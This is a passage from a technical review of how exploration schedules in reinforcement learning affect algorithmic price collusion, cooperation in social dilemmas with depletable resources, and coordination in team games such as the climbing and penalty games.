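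### What buyers pay, and for how long

Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, at a discount factor of 0.95, a seller's earnings after round 165 add less than 0.1 percent to its total discounted profit. The sellers in the 2020 experiment needed at least 400,000 rounds to settle. For profits that late to matter, the discount factor would have to be about 0.99998. But in the two-price market, the share of collusive equilibria fell towards zero as the discount factor approached one.

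*Artificial Collusion* adds that the sellers must use the same algorithm and settings and start at the same moment, which suggests that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. These are good reasons to doubt that independent firms would end up in this situation, but they are less reassuring for buyers if firms do. At one price a day, 400,000 rounds take about 1,100 years, but at one price a minute they take about nine months. Buyers then pay the high price from that point on, whatever discount factor the sellers use.

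Buyers may also pay more while the programs are still exploring. In the 2020 market, random prices average 1.70, well above the Nash price, because most of the available prices are above it. den Boer and colleagues show that two sellers pricing at random would earn over a fifth less than at the Nash equilibrium if the available prices were spread evenly around the Nash price. Early profits therefore depend on which prices the designer makes available, not on collusion.

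A buyer pays the same high price whether or not it is a mistake, but the cause affects how long the price is likely to last. A locked-in price can persist indefinitely if nobody experiments, though Chica and colleagues point out that one firm with a different pricing rule can move the market away from it. A price that sellers defend by punishment can survive an occasional cut. The remedies also differ, since forbidding programs to use rivals' past prices would remove punishment by rivals, but Courthoud's sellers charged high prices even though they could not see those past prices.

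Prices set by human sellers are another benchmark for the harm to buyers. Werner (2025) ran market experiments with people in the same environment as simulated pricing algorithms. With two firms, prices stayed the same or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three firms, algorithms weakened competition if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied both explanations in simulated financial markets. According to The Decoder's *AI trading bots can independently learn to coordinate for higher profits*, some programs earned extra profits through a shared learning bias that led them all to avoid aggressive trading after bad experiences. Another mechanism produced profits above the competitive level. Under both, trading volume fell and prices became less accurate.

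## Exploration rates chosen by competing designers

Most of the experiments so far gave both agents the same exploration schedule. Competing firms would each choose their own schedule, considering only their own profit. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) notes that researchers usually justify equal settings by assuming that every firm has access to the same technology, but access alone doesn't give two firms a reason to choose the same settings. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studies sellers run by language models, says real firms will probably buy from different vendors and predicts less collusion when they do.

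Two papers treat the choice of settings as a game between the programs' owners and reach seemingly opposite conclusions. Conjeaud (2023) proves in *Spontaneous Coupling of Q-Learning Algorithms in Equilibrium*, an early version of *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, that every equilibrium between competing owners features some cooperation. Carissimo and colleagues find that competing owners end up with nearly competitive prices, and argue that highly collusive prices require owners to coordinate their settings.

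### When only one agent explores

In Conjeaud's two-stage game, owners first choose their agents' exploration rates simultaneously. The agents, which are memoryless Q-learners, then repeatedly play a game such as the common-pool prisoner's dilemma, and each owner receives its agent's long-run payoff.

Cooperation breaks down if one agent explores and the other never does. An agent that never explores updates only the action it currently prefers, so the lower of its two Q-values can never rise. That value changes only when the higher one drops below it and becomes the new lower value. Each spell of defection by the exploring agent can push the non-explorer's Q-values down further, until the non-explorer takes the same action in every round.

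The explorer keeps trying both actions against this fixed partner and correctly learns that defection earns 2 − g more. Once the explorer switches to defection, a non-explorer that was still cooperating would earn about 1.89 a round with g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1. That is less than the 2 that defection guarantees, so the non-explorer ends up defecting too, unless its initial estimate of defection's payoff was very low. It then earns 2 + gε/2, or 2.09, because the explorer sometimes cooperates at random. Those random moves reduce the explorer's own earnings to 2 − (2 − g)ε/2, or 1.99.

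If neither agent explores, they can cooperate in every round. Two agents with identical, optimistic starting tables lower their estimates together until the estimate for cooperation reaches its true value, and then they keep cooperating.

### Which matched rates can last

The table below gives both owners' payoffs per round at g = 1.8, with the first owner's payoff first. This illustration combines the payoffs just derived with Banchio and Mantegazza's formula for equal rates, and assumes that agents with equal rates start from identical, optimistic tables.

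| | Second owner chooses 0 | Second owner chooses 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First owner chooses 0 | 3.60, 3.60 | 2.09, 1.99 |
| First owner chooses 0.1 | 1.99, 2.09 | 3.51, 3.51 |

Both matched pairs are equilibria because an owner who switched alone would lose at least 1.4 a round. The owners face a coordination problem even though their agents play a prisoner's dilemma.

Matching exploration rates is not always an equilibrium. If the second rate is 0.7 instead of 0.1, two agents using it always learn to defect and earn 2.56 each, but an owner who turned exploration off would earn 2.63. At rates below the threshold of about 0.67, cooperating agents earn at least 2.8, while an owner who turned exploration off would earn at most 2.6. For neither owner to gain by switching from a matched rate to zero, the agents must therefore cooperate at that rate, and whether they do also depends on their starting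 values. At ε = 0.1, for example, two agents that have learned to defect earn 2.08 each, and either owner could get 2.09 by turning exploration off.

### Why owners explore too much

When owners can also choose rates other than these two, Conjeaud's simulations indicate that the equilibria are symmetric. In both the prisoner's dilemma and price competition, owners choose higher exploration rates than would maximize their joint profit.

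Owners may choose higher rates because each counts only its own payoff. When an agent defects at random against a cooperating partner, its owner gains 0.2 and the other owner loses 1.8. More exploration also shortens the periods of cooperation, which hurts both owners and probably limits how far the rates rise. The gain from random defection exists only if some cooperation survives unequal rates, so it is absent when the other agent never explores.

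The proof that every equilibrium has some collusion assumes only that the companies' machines have limited capacities. The extreme cases show roughly why the result holds. An owner can always turn exploration off. If the rival explores, turning it off earns the owner more than the joint-defection payoff of 2, and if the rival does not explore either, the two agents may cooperate. So there is no equilibrium in which both owners are certain to earn only 2.

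Conjeaud counts any payoff above the Nash level as collusive, so even two defecting agents qualify because they sometimes cooperate at random. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* found the same effect in simulated pricing. At higher constant values of ε, its measure of collusion first fell and then rose again. The sellers at high ε had not learned collusive strategies but were charging high prices at random more often.

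Conjeaud's *Algorithmic collusion under competitive design* stresses that the agents reach collusive behaviour with positive probability in equilibrium, while a 2025 conference abstract of the same title stresses that the strategic choice of exploration hampers collusion. The first finding is relative to no collusion, and the second is relative to what the owners could achieve together. If competition pushed both rates from 0.1 to 0.5, for instance, cooperating agents would earn 3.12 instead of 3.51, so the owners would lose part of the gain from cooperation but still earn far more than 2.

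### A game over three settings

Carissimo and colleagues let the owner of each learning program choose a constant exploration rate, a learning rate and a discount factor. Two sellers with no costs choose whole-number prices from 0 to 6 and remember the rival's last price. The cheaper seller serves all buyers, who buy 6 − p units at price p. It is an equilibrium of the stage game for both to charge 1 and earn 2.5 each, though they would earn 4.5 each if both charged the monopoly price of 3. An owner's payoff is its average profit over all 40,000 rounds, including those when its program is still learning.

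Each owner has 1,000 options, with ten possible values for each of three settings. The researchers simulated each of the million pairs of options 40 times and found a single equilibrium, in which both owners choose an exploration rate of 0.278, a learning rate of 0.12 and a discount factor of 0.22. At this equilibrium, the programs pick a price at random in more than a quarter of rounds. Prices are noisy, and profits are only slightly above the competitive level.

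The low discount factor may explain this as much as the exploration rate does, since programs with low discount factors also priced almost competitively in the 2020 pricing experiment. The owners in this game value every round equally but choose programs that put most of the weight on the current one. The result therefore doesn't show that competition over exploration rates alone would lower prices.

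Carissimo and colleagues also looked for pairs of settings at which neither owner could earn more without the other earning less. All of these pairs are asymmetric. One program learns fast, explores often and gives the future a lot of weight, while the other learns slowly, explores little and gives the future little weight. The second earns more. Because these settings are not best replies to each other, the researchers conclude that owners would have to agree on them, an arrangement they call "algorithm orchestration".

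They extend this conclusion to the steady high prices that other studies found when exploration faded over time. Their simulations support this extension less well, because owners could choose only constant exploration rates. The simulations therefore cannot show whether one fading schedule would be a good reply to another.

In *Beyond Human Intervention*, the researchers fixed the speed at which one seller's exploration faded and varied the other's. Slower fading brought higher long-term profits, the opposite of the pattern in the 2020 pricing experiment. Neither comparison shows which pair of schedules would be an equilibrium.

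Carissimo and colleagues also propose a test for regulators. Noisy, similar and low prices would be consistent with competing designers, whereas steady high prices or clean price cycles would be evidence that the designers had colluded. But a seller whose program had stopped learning, or who set a fixed price, would also produce steady prices. The researchers say the main limitation of their work is not knowing which algorithms companies use.

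### Where the two accounts differ

| | Conjeaud | Carissimo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What owners choose | Exploration rate | Exploration rate, learning rate and discount factor |
| What agents remember | Nothing | The rival's last price |
| Which rounds count | The long run | All 40,000, including early learning |
| What makes an outcome collusive | Payoffs above the Nash level | Settings that are not best replies to each other |

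Much of the disagreement is about the word "collusion". The equilibrium that Carissimo and colleagues call competitive yields slightly more than the Nash level, so it would be collusive under Conjeaud's definition. Conjeaud's owners play best replies to each other, so under Carissimo and colleagues' definition they are not colluding, however much their agents cooperate. Neither definition requires agents to punish deviations.

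The result also depends on which rounds count. When Carissimo and colleagues judged the programs only by what they had learned by the end, the equilibrium exploration rate rose from 0.278 to 0.44 and the discount factor from 0.22 to 0.99. When early mistakes don't count, owners can let their programs explore more, and they also choose much more patient ones.

A program's long-run profits depend on how many rounds count as the long run. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, a later version of their work on vanishing exploration, show that the time memoryless sellers need to return to the Nash price grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. An owner who counts profits over a few million rounds may therefore see lasting high prices, even though the same program would earn roughly competitive profits over an endless run. Xu and Zhao also find that prices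 reach the Nash level in a manageable time if at least one seller does not explore unprofitable actions. One owner can therefore end high prices for both sellers without stopping exploration, by changing which actions its program tries.

### Other games between owners

Not all such games have a symmetric equilibrium like those in the two pricing models. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, simulated 100 memoryless Q-learners choosing among three routes, one of them a shortcut. Each trip takes 2 units of time if all the agents take the shortcut and 1.5 if they split evenly between the other two routes. The group travels fastest when everyone's ε is about 0.01, because the agents then repeatedly leave the congested shortcut and drift back to it. But when everyone else uses that rate, a single owner does better with a higher one, since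 its agent detects sooner when the shortcut is fast again. When everyone else explores a lot, the best reply is to explore little, so no rate is stable if everyone uses it.

Competition can also lead to too little exploration. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studies two firms that learn only from the users who choose them. Under intense competition, both firms commit to greedy algorithms, which leaves users worse off. A firm that experiments risks losing the customers it needs to learn from. A seller in the pricing simulations doesn't face this risk, because it keeps receiving data no matter how badly its last price did.

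Agents may cooperate much more if their owners can adjust something other than exploration. In *Learned Collusion*, each owner can add a small bonus to its agent's estimate for cooperation before the agent compares its two actions. When one owner adds a bonus worth 4 percent of the value of long-lasting defection, the frequency of cooperation rises from 16 to 50 percent. Both owners gain, though the one that adds the bonus gains less. The owners choose equal bonuses in two equilibria, 4 percent each in one and 6 percent each in the other, and the 4 percent bonuses eliminate long phases of defection. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) widens the choice further by letting owners pick an already trained policy and a rule for adapting it during play.

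### Shared defaults and common suppliers

In all these games, owners search for their best settings. Many real owners may keep the defaults, and two firms that install the same product would then have equal exploration rates without communicating. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a shared default of 0.1 would be stable, because neither owner would gain by turning exploration off. In the congestion game, an attentive owner would always want to change the default.

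In the market that Carissimo and colleagues study, the most profitable outcomes require unequal settings, so a shared default would not produce them. A common supplier could give its two customers different settings, but it would have to persuade one of them to accept the less profitable program. Carissimo and colleagues see a conflict of interest where internet platforms distribute pricing algorithms to their own sellers, since a platform can tune all the algorithms together. Banchio and Mantegazza cite a model by Joseph Harrington in which a monopoly supplier may build collusive tendencies into its algorithm so it can charge more for the licence. Some states have begun to regulate pricing algorithms, especially those that competitors use jointly, according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*.

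Firms may not need identical exploration schedules to keep prices high. In the 2020 pricing experiment, profits stayed high even when one seller explored for twice as long as the other. Independent suppliers that follow the same textbook advice might choose schedules at least that similar.

Firms would then have to discover that other settings earn more. Carissimo and colleagues needed about 4,630 days of computing time to find the best replies in a market with seven prices and a known rival, though running simulations in parallel reduced this to a week. A firm tuning its program in a real market would have to test each setting on its own customers while its rivals were changing their settings too.

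## Exploration in social dilemmas with a changing environment

In the games so far, the agents' actions did not change the payoffs available in later rounds, but in many real dilemmas they do. Boats that catch too many fish leave fewer for the next season, so defection can destroy the resource that makes cooperation worthwhile. Cooperation is also no longer a single action, because a crew cooperates by fishing moderately all season. Exploration can help agents learn to protect a resource, but if that takes many coordinated steps, random actions seldom produce the whole sequence.

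### A prisoner's dilemma that can degrade

In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse a game with two states. In the prosperous state, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 5, so each earns 4 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. A lone defector earns 5 and its partner loses 1. The environment stays prosperous if both cooperate. If either defects, it degrades, and both earn nothing until it recovers. It has a 5 percent chance of recovering in each round, whatever the agents do, so recovery takes 20 rounds on average.

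At a discount factor of 0.9, permanent joint cooperation is worth 40 to each agent in the prosperous state and 12.4 in the degraded one. An agent that defects against a steady cooperator gains 1 immediately but loses about 24.8 in future value, so cooperating is worth 23.8 more. Against a steady defector, the environment degrades whatever the agent does, so defecting is worth 1 more. Joint cooperation and joint defection are therefore both stable without exploration.

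These agents see only the current state and cannot remember what their partner did. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, point out that an agent needs such a memory to reward past cooperation. In their two test games, agents that saw only the current screen could not sustain cooperation. The agents here can sustain it in the degradable game because losing the resource lowers a defector's payoff even if the partner does not respond.

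### Preferences that fade

Each agent in this game is an actor-critic learner. The critic estimates the value of each action in each state, and the actor holds the action probabilities and shifts them towards the actions with higher estimates. An entropy bonus pulls the probabilities back towards equality. Its weight η is the exploration rate, which has the same role as the temperature T in softmax exploration.

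Geng and colleagues assume that the critic learns much faster than the actor, so that its estimates are accurate before the policy changes much. Let z be the logarithm of an agent's odds of cooperating, ln(x/(1 − x)), and let D be the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting. On average, learning then follows

dz/dt = D − ηz

The agent's preference z moves with the value difference and decays at the exploration rate. Solving the equation gives

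z(t) = e^(−ηt) z(0) + ∫ e^(−η(t−u)) D(u) du

where the integral runs over all times u from 0 to t. The starting preference and every past value difference lose weight exponentially, with a memory time of 1/η, after which they retain 37 percent of their weight. Without exploration, the preference is the starting preference plus the sum of all past differences, so an old advantage counts for ever.

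The actor's learning rate sets the unit of time here, so the memory can last for a very large number of rounds. Geng and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ in some simulations, and at that rate η = 0.1 would give a memory time of 100 million rounds.

### Too little and too much exploration

Learning comes to rest when z = D/η. Both agents cooperate with the same probability x at any rest point of the degradable game, so with these payoffs the rest points solve

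ln(x/(1 − x)) = D(x)/η, where D(x) = −1 + 2.483x² / (0.721 − 0.621x²)

The table gives the solutions for the four exploration rates that the paper illustrates. The percentages are probabilities of cooperating in the prosperous state. If both agents start with the same probability, they end up at the lower rest point when they start below the dividing point and at the upper one when they start above it.

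| η | Lower stable rest point | Dividing point | Upper stable rest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 47% | over 99.99% |
| 1.5 | none | none | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 52% | 82% | 99.96% |
| 5.5 | 51% | none | none |

At η = 0.5, about half of all starting policies lead to cooperation, including those where the two agents start differently. At η = 1.5, all starting policies lead to cooperation. At η = 3, many lead to agents that cooperate only about half of the time, and at η = 5.5, all starting policies lead to this outcome.

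Exploration weakens every preference, so a preference lasts only if a difference in value keeps restoring it. At these rest points, defection is worth at most 1 more than cooperation, while cooperation can be worth up to 23.8 more than defection. A moderate η therefore removes the preference for defection and leaves the preference for cooperation almost intact. The defecting rest point disappears at η ≈ 0.89, when agents there already cooperate about 40 percent of the time. Once both agents cooperate more than 48 percent of the time, cooperation has the higher value, and they move to near-complete cooperation.

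Above η ≈ 1.96, a new rest point appears at a cooperation probability slightly above one half, and above about 4.7 the upper rest point no longer exists. Cooperating half of the time preserves very little of the resource, because both agents have to cooperate in the same round. At η = 5.5 both cooperate in about a quarter of prosperous rounds, so the environment is prosperous only 6 percent of the time. Each agent earns about 0.13 a round, compared with almost 4 at η = 1.5.

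The benefit of exploration also depends on how much the agents value the future. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same calculation gives the opposite result. The cooperative rest point vanishes at η ≈ 0.74, while a mostly defecting one exists at every η. When both agents cooperate half the time, cooperating is worth 0.10 more than defecting at a discount factor of 0.9 but 0.44 less at 0.5. As in the stag hunt with softmax learners, exploration favours the action that does better when behaviour is close to random. Geng and colleagues likewise note that exploration gives cooperation no payoff advantage of its own, so it helps only where something else already makes cooperation worthwhile.

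### Suppressing chaos

The same paper studies a version of matching pennies with two states. The first agent wins if the coins match in one state and if they differ in the other. The state switches whenever the first agent plays heads.

Without exploration, learning never settles at a point where both agents randomise. Geng and colleagues prove this by tracking a region of starting policies. Learning may stretch the region in some directions and squeeze it in others, but a weighted measure of its volume stays constant, so the region cannot shrink to a point. When the agents ignore the future, their policies follow closed cycles. At a discount factor of 0.95, their behaviour is chaotic, and starting probabilities that differ by 0.001 lead to very different paths.

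An exploration rate of 0.1 was enough to remove the chaos at every discount factor tested. At a discount factor of 0.95, agents from ten different starting policies all ended up playing heads half the time. In general, to remove the chaos, the exploration rate η must exceed the fastest rate at which the agents' responses to each other amplify a small deviation from the rest point.

Exploration does not suppress chaos in every learner. Banchio and Mantegazza's epsilon-greedy agents behaved chaotically despite constant exploration. Their estimates could become outdated, whereas the critics in this analysis have accurate estimates for all actions.

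### Why low exploration helped in the repeated game

Among learners that remember the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, low exploration generally favoured cooperation. This is compatible with the benefit of moderate exploration here, because "moderate" means different things in the two cases. At η = 1.5, cooperation is worth so much more than defection that a cooperating agent defects only about once in eight million choices. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 defects in 5 percent of rounds, however much reward it loses by doing so. Two such agents would keep the environment prosperous only about a third of the time, even if both always preferred cooperation.

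Pavlov sustains cooperation through the partner's punishment, which exploration weakens. In the degradable game, the incentive to cooperate comes from the environment, which any defection is certain to degrade, however much the agents explore. A partner that often defects at random still makes cooperation less valuable, because the environment will then degrade anyway. But softmax-like exploration makes such defections very rare while cooperation has a much higher estimated value than defection.

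The agents' starting points also matter. Bertrand and colleagues chose starting values that lead agents from defection to Pavlov without any random actions, so exploration could only disrupt that path. Geng and colleagues considered all starting policies that give each action some probability, including strong preferences for defection, which the agents abandon only if exploration weakens them. Even in the repeated game, very low exploration slowed Barfuss and Meylahn's learners, which started from random values.

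### Cooperation as a course of behaviour

The degradable game still gives agents a single action called "cooperate". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced games in which agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as whether to do so. These games last many steps, and cooperation is a property of an agent's whole policy. To check that a game is a sequential social dilemma, the researchers match trained policies labelled as cooperative or defecting against each other and enter their total rewards in a two-by-two table. The game qualifies if the table shows that joint cooperation is best for the group but greed or fear gives each agent a reason to defect.

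In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove an agent from the game for a while, leaving all the apples to its rival. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and the reward for a capture is larger when both are nearby. The agents, which were independent deep Q-learners, fired more often when apples were scarce and hunted together more when the reward for joint captures was larger.

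Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so one could not predict this difference from the payoff tables alone.

The study varied the environment, the discount factor, the network size and the amount of stored experience, but used the same exploration schedule in every run, with ε falling linearly from 1 to 0.1. The results therefore cannot show how exploration affected cooperation. Even at ε = 0.1, an agent would fire the beam at random about 12 times in a 1,000-step episode, because the beam is one of eight available actions.

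*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) used the same schedule in a game where a group of agents shares a field of apples. An apple can regrow only if others remain nearby. Its chance of regrowing in each step is 1 percent with one or two apples nearby, 5 percent with three or four, and 10 percent with more. Once agents strip an area, nothing grows there until the next episode.

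Early in training, the agents moved at random, which kept the field healthy. After about 900 episodes, they found apples so well that they stripped the field, and their harvest fell to less than half of what they had collected at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned to remove each other with a beam, which left fewer agents harvesting and let the apples recover. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses a similar game called Harvest, describes this as sustainability through exclusion, without voluntary restraint.

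Random behaviour thus protected the resource at first, but this doesn't show that reducing exploration more slowly would have prevented the collapse. During training, the agents explored less and also became more skilled, and Perolat and colleagues did not separate the effects of these two changes.

### Random moves and whole behaviours

In a game like this, an agent does not really try conservation by taking a single random step away from an apple. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) explain in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* that an epsilon-greedy agent's chance of following any consistent course by random moves falls exponentially with the length of the course. In their open grid, agents with ε up to 0.5 rarely left a narrow band around their usual path.

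With eight actions and ε = 0.1, an agent takes any particular non-greedy action with probability 1/80. It takes a particular sequence of three such actions about once in 512,000 attempts, and a sequence of five about once in 3.3 billion. Leibo and colleagues trained their Gathering agents for 40 million steps. Many different sequences may count as cooperation, which makes it more likely that an agent tries one, but longer sequences are still exponentially rarer. Random sequences are much more common early in training, when ε is close to 1, but the other agents are then also acting at random, so an agent learns little about how skilled partners would respond.

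Cooperation may also bring no reward until the agent has kept it up for some time. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when the waste in a river exceeds a threshold. According to *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), each episode starts with waste just above that threshold. Cleaning brings no immediate reward, the apples grow elsewhere, and new waste keeps appearing. An agent that cleans once and wanders off may never see the benefit, or other agents may collect the apples. More random moves can also interrupt an agent that has begun to clean. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is limited in this respect because it applies to single actions.

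To explore whole behaviours, an agent has to persist with an experiment. Dabney and colleagues have the agent repeat a randomly chosen action for a random number of steps. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) has it draw a complete set of plausible value estimates at random and act on them for an episode. This second method is meant to avoid a problem with epsilon-greedy and softmax exploration, which can need learning times that grow exponentially with the number of states. Action repetition and randomized value functions both come from research on single agents, and persistence alone doesn't make a partner cooperate at the same time.

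Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, addressed that problem by changing the rewards during training. They trained pairs of agents on many altered versions of a game, tested the pairs in the original game, and trained the best pair further in that game. In their Monster-Hunt game, two agents earn 5 each for catching a monster together, an agent that meets it alone loses 2, and an apple is worth 2. An altered version might reward only joint catches, so that agents learn to hunt together before they face the penalty for meeting the monster alone.

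Their theorem for the stag hunt shows how much this can help. Agents that start from random policies and follow their own rewards reach the stag equilibrium with probability at most (2k + k²)/(1 + 2k + k²), where k is the gain from joining a stag hunter divided by the loss from hunting stag alone. For the first stag hunt in this report, k = 1/3 and the limit is 44 percent. If the loss were 100 times the gain, the limit would be about 2 percent. With N randomly altered games, the chance that at least one pair finds the stag equilibrium is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which is over 99 percent for N = 10.

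Tang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, in which two players can hunt together but the larger can eat the smaller. In the version with no penalty for losing mass, an exploration bonus for unfamiliar situations produced no cooperation and an average reward of 3.2, while training with altered rewards produced regular cooperation and an average reward of 8.9. The averages come from only three training runs per method. The designer also selects both agents' policies together, which separate owners of independent learners could not do.

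### The few direct tests

Few experiments vary only the exploration schedule in games with a depletable resource. Several studies are similar, but most of them vary exploration among agents that play simpler games with neighbours or chosen partners.

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid to play a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. The agents explored by softmax with a temperature that fell during training. More exploration during training led to less cooperation afterwards, especially when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. But all 900 agents shared one neural network, so each agent's exploration changed the estimates of all the others. Splitting the agents into ten groups with separate networks reduced the loss of cooperation. So did giving the network the stage of training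 and the amount of exploration as inputs. The game had no resource to protect, so this result does not contradict the benefit that Geng and colleagues found.

In *MAPPO-LCR* (2025), agents on a grid contributed to public goods. A larger entropy bonus helped them escape from defection when the return on contributions was low, but slowed their progress to full cooperation when the return was high. This resembles the pattern in the degradable game, although the agents on the grid learned with a shared critic.

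Two other studies found that exploration could be too low or too high. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents that explored too little did not reach cooperation even with twice as many episodes, while those that explored more changed strategy faster but ended up cooperating less. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), cooperation rose slightly as the baseline exploration rate increased from a very low level, then dropped sharply. It returned towards 50 percent as choices became random, so a cooperation rate near one half at high exploration does not show that agents have learned to cooperate.

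Raising the entropy weight does not always change the outcome. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) trained independent PPO agents in a mixed-motive game at four entropy weights from 0.005 to 0.20. At every weight, most runs collapsed to an outcome in which the agents appropriated nothing. The test covered only one combination of reward settings, which was already prone to this collapse.

Studies of more complex games usually don't vary the exploration schedule. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) trained agents on a version of Harvest from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games, and lists a single entropy schedule that falls from 0.8 to 0.05. Other researchers increased cooperation in Cleanup through intrinsic motivation, which adds terms to an agent's reward. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reviews several such terms.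 One of them, from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), rewards an agent for actions that strongly affect what others do next. These terms change which behaviour is rewarded, so their success provides little evidence about how exploration schedules affect cooperation.

Computing time may be one reason for the lack of direct tests, since agents need many steps to learn these games and comparing schedules multiplies the number of runs. *SocialJax* (2025) offers nine sequential social dilemmas that run much faster on graphics processors, so such comparisons would take less time.

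## Exploration in team games and cooperative benchmarks

All agents in a team game receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense, as they could in a social dilemma. The best outcome for the group is therefore always a Nash equilibrium. Independent learners can still miss that outcome because they judge their actions by the rewards they receive while their teammates are exploring.

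### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced the standard example, the climbing game, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Column agent plays a | Column agent plays b | Column agent plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row agent plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
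| Row agent plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a partner that chooses at random, the row agent earns on average −6.3 from a, −5.7 from b and 1.7 from c. The column agent earns −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore learn to play c during early exploration, much as a random partner makes hare the better choice in the stag hunt. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the term "relative overgeneralization" for this drift towards a safe but inferior joint policy.

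When both agents play c, the reward is 5. This is not an equilibrium, because the row agent can raise the reward to 6 by switching to b. But while the column agent explores, it sometimes plays a, which gives a reward of −30 if the row agent is playing b. Switching therefore raises the expected reward only once the column agent's ε is below 0.12. The column agent can then raise the reward to 7 by also switching to b, but this improves the expected reward only if the row agent's ε is below about 0.08.

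The climb ends there because an agent that tries a alone gets −30. If the partner plays only a and b, a is better than b only when the partner plays a at least 47 percent of the time. Exploration makes the best equilibrium, where both agents play a, hard to find. But it is unlikely to drive away agents that have already found it, since they would keep preferring a at any ε below about 0.52.

Claus and Boutilier's simulated agents, which used softmax exploration with a falling temperature, followed this path from 5 through 6 to 7. Claus and Boutilier argue that such learners almost surely reach an equilibrium if exploration fades while they still try every action infinitely often, but it need not be the best one. Fading exploration also slows the climb, because switching actions becomes worthwhile only once the agents explore little enough, and the less they explore, the longer they take to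 discover that it is worthwhile.

### Changing only the cooling speed

In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) tested cooling schedules in the penalty game, another of Claus and Boutilier's games. Each of the two agents receives 10 if both play a or both play c, 2 if both play b, −100 if one plays a and the other c, and 0 otherwise. Against a random partner, b again has the highest expected reward.

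The agents were ordinary Q-learners with softmax exploration, and the temperature fell by a fixed proportion every round for 3,000 rounds. The table shows the share of 1,000 runs in which they learned to earn 10, and the number of rounds each schedule kept the temperature between 25 and 0.4.

| Starting temperature | Temperature kept each round | Rounds between 25 and 0.4 | Runs that learned to earn 10 |
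|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 90% | 39 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 411 | 61.7% |
| 5,000 | 99.5% | 825 | 84% |
| 500 | 99.5% | 825 | 85.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 825 | 84.8% |
| 5,000 | 99.7% | 1,237 | 96.6% |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 353 | 73.4% |

The smooth softmax equation suggests why this range matters. At temperatures between about 0.4 and 25, a state in which both agents favour b and are indifferent between a and c is unstable. If one agent plays a slightly more often than c, a becomes much better than c for its partner, and each agent's shift towards a reinforces the other's. Below 0.4, the agents try a and c too rarely for this to happen, so agents that cool quickly get stuck on b.

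Starting at a temperature of 100, 500 or 5,000 gave almost the same result, so time spent at higher temperatures made little difference. The slowest schedule did worse because its runs ended at a temperature of about 12, soon after entering the useful range. The equation can explain the pattern only roughly, since these agents learned about some actions faster than others.

In the climbing game, ordinary Q-learners reached the highest payoff, 11, in only 16 percent of runs, even with the best exploration schedule that Matignon and colleagues found.

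### Optimism about teammates

Agents can also keep exploring as before but learn less from bad results, on the assumption that a teammate's experiment may have caused them. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, takes this furthest. Each agent starts with low values and only ever raises them:

Q(s, a) ← max { Q(s, a), r + δ max Q(s′, a′) }

In the climbing game, each agent's value estimate for action a soon reaches 11, however often a has given it a payoff of −30. The estimate never falls afterwards, whereas optimistic starting values fade with experience.

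Agents also need a way to settle on the same equilibrium when several are equally good. In the penalty game, two agents earn 10 if both play a or both play c, but they can lose 100 if they choose separately and one plays a while the other plays c. In distributed Q-learning, an agent changes its preferred action only when another action's value becomes strictly higher. Both agents earn their first 10 in the same round, so they keep the matching actions that produced it. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that distributed Q-learning finds the best joint policy when rewards and the environment are deterministic.

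Random rewards mislead these agents because they judge an action by the highest reward it has produced, even if that reward was luck. In one version of the climbing game, the agents receive 14 or 0 with equal probability when both choose b. The average reward is still 7, but the agents remember 14 and prefer b to the joint action that gives 11. This change reduced the success rate of distributed Q-learning from 100 percent to 7 percent.

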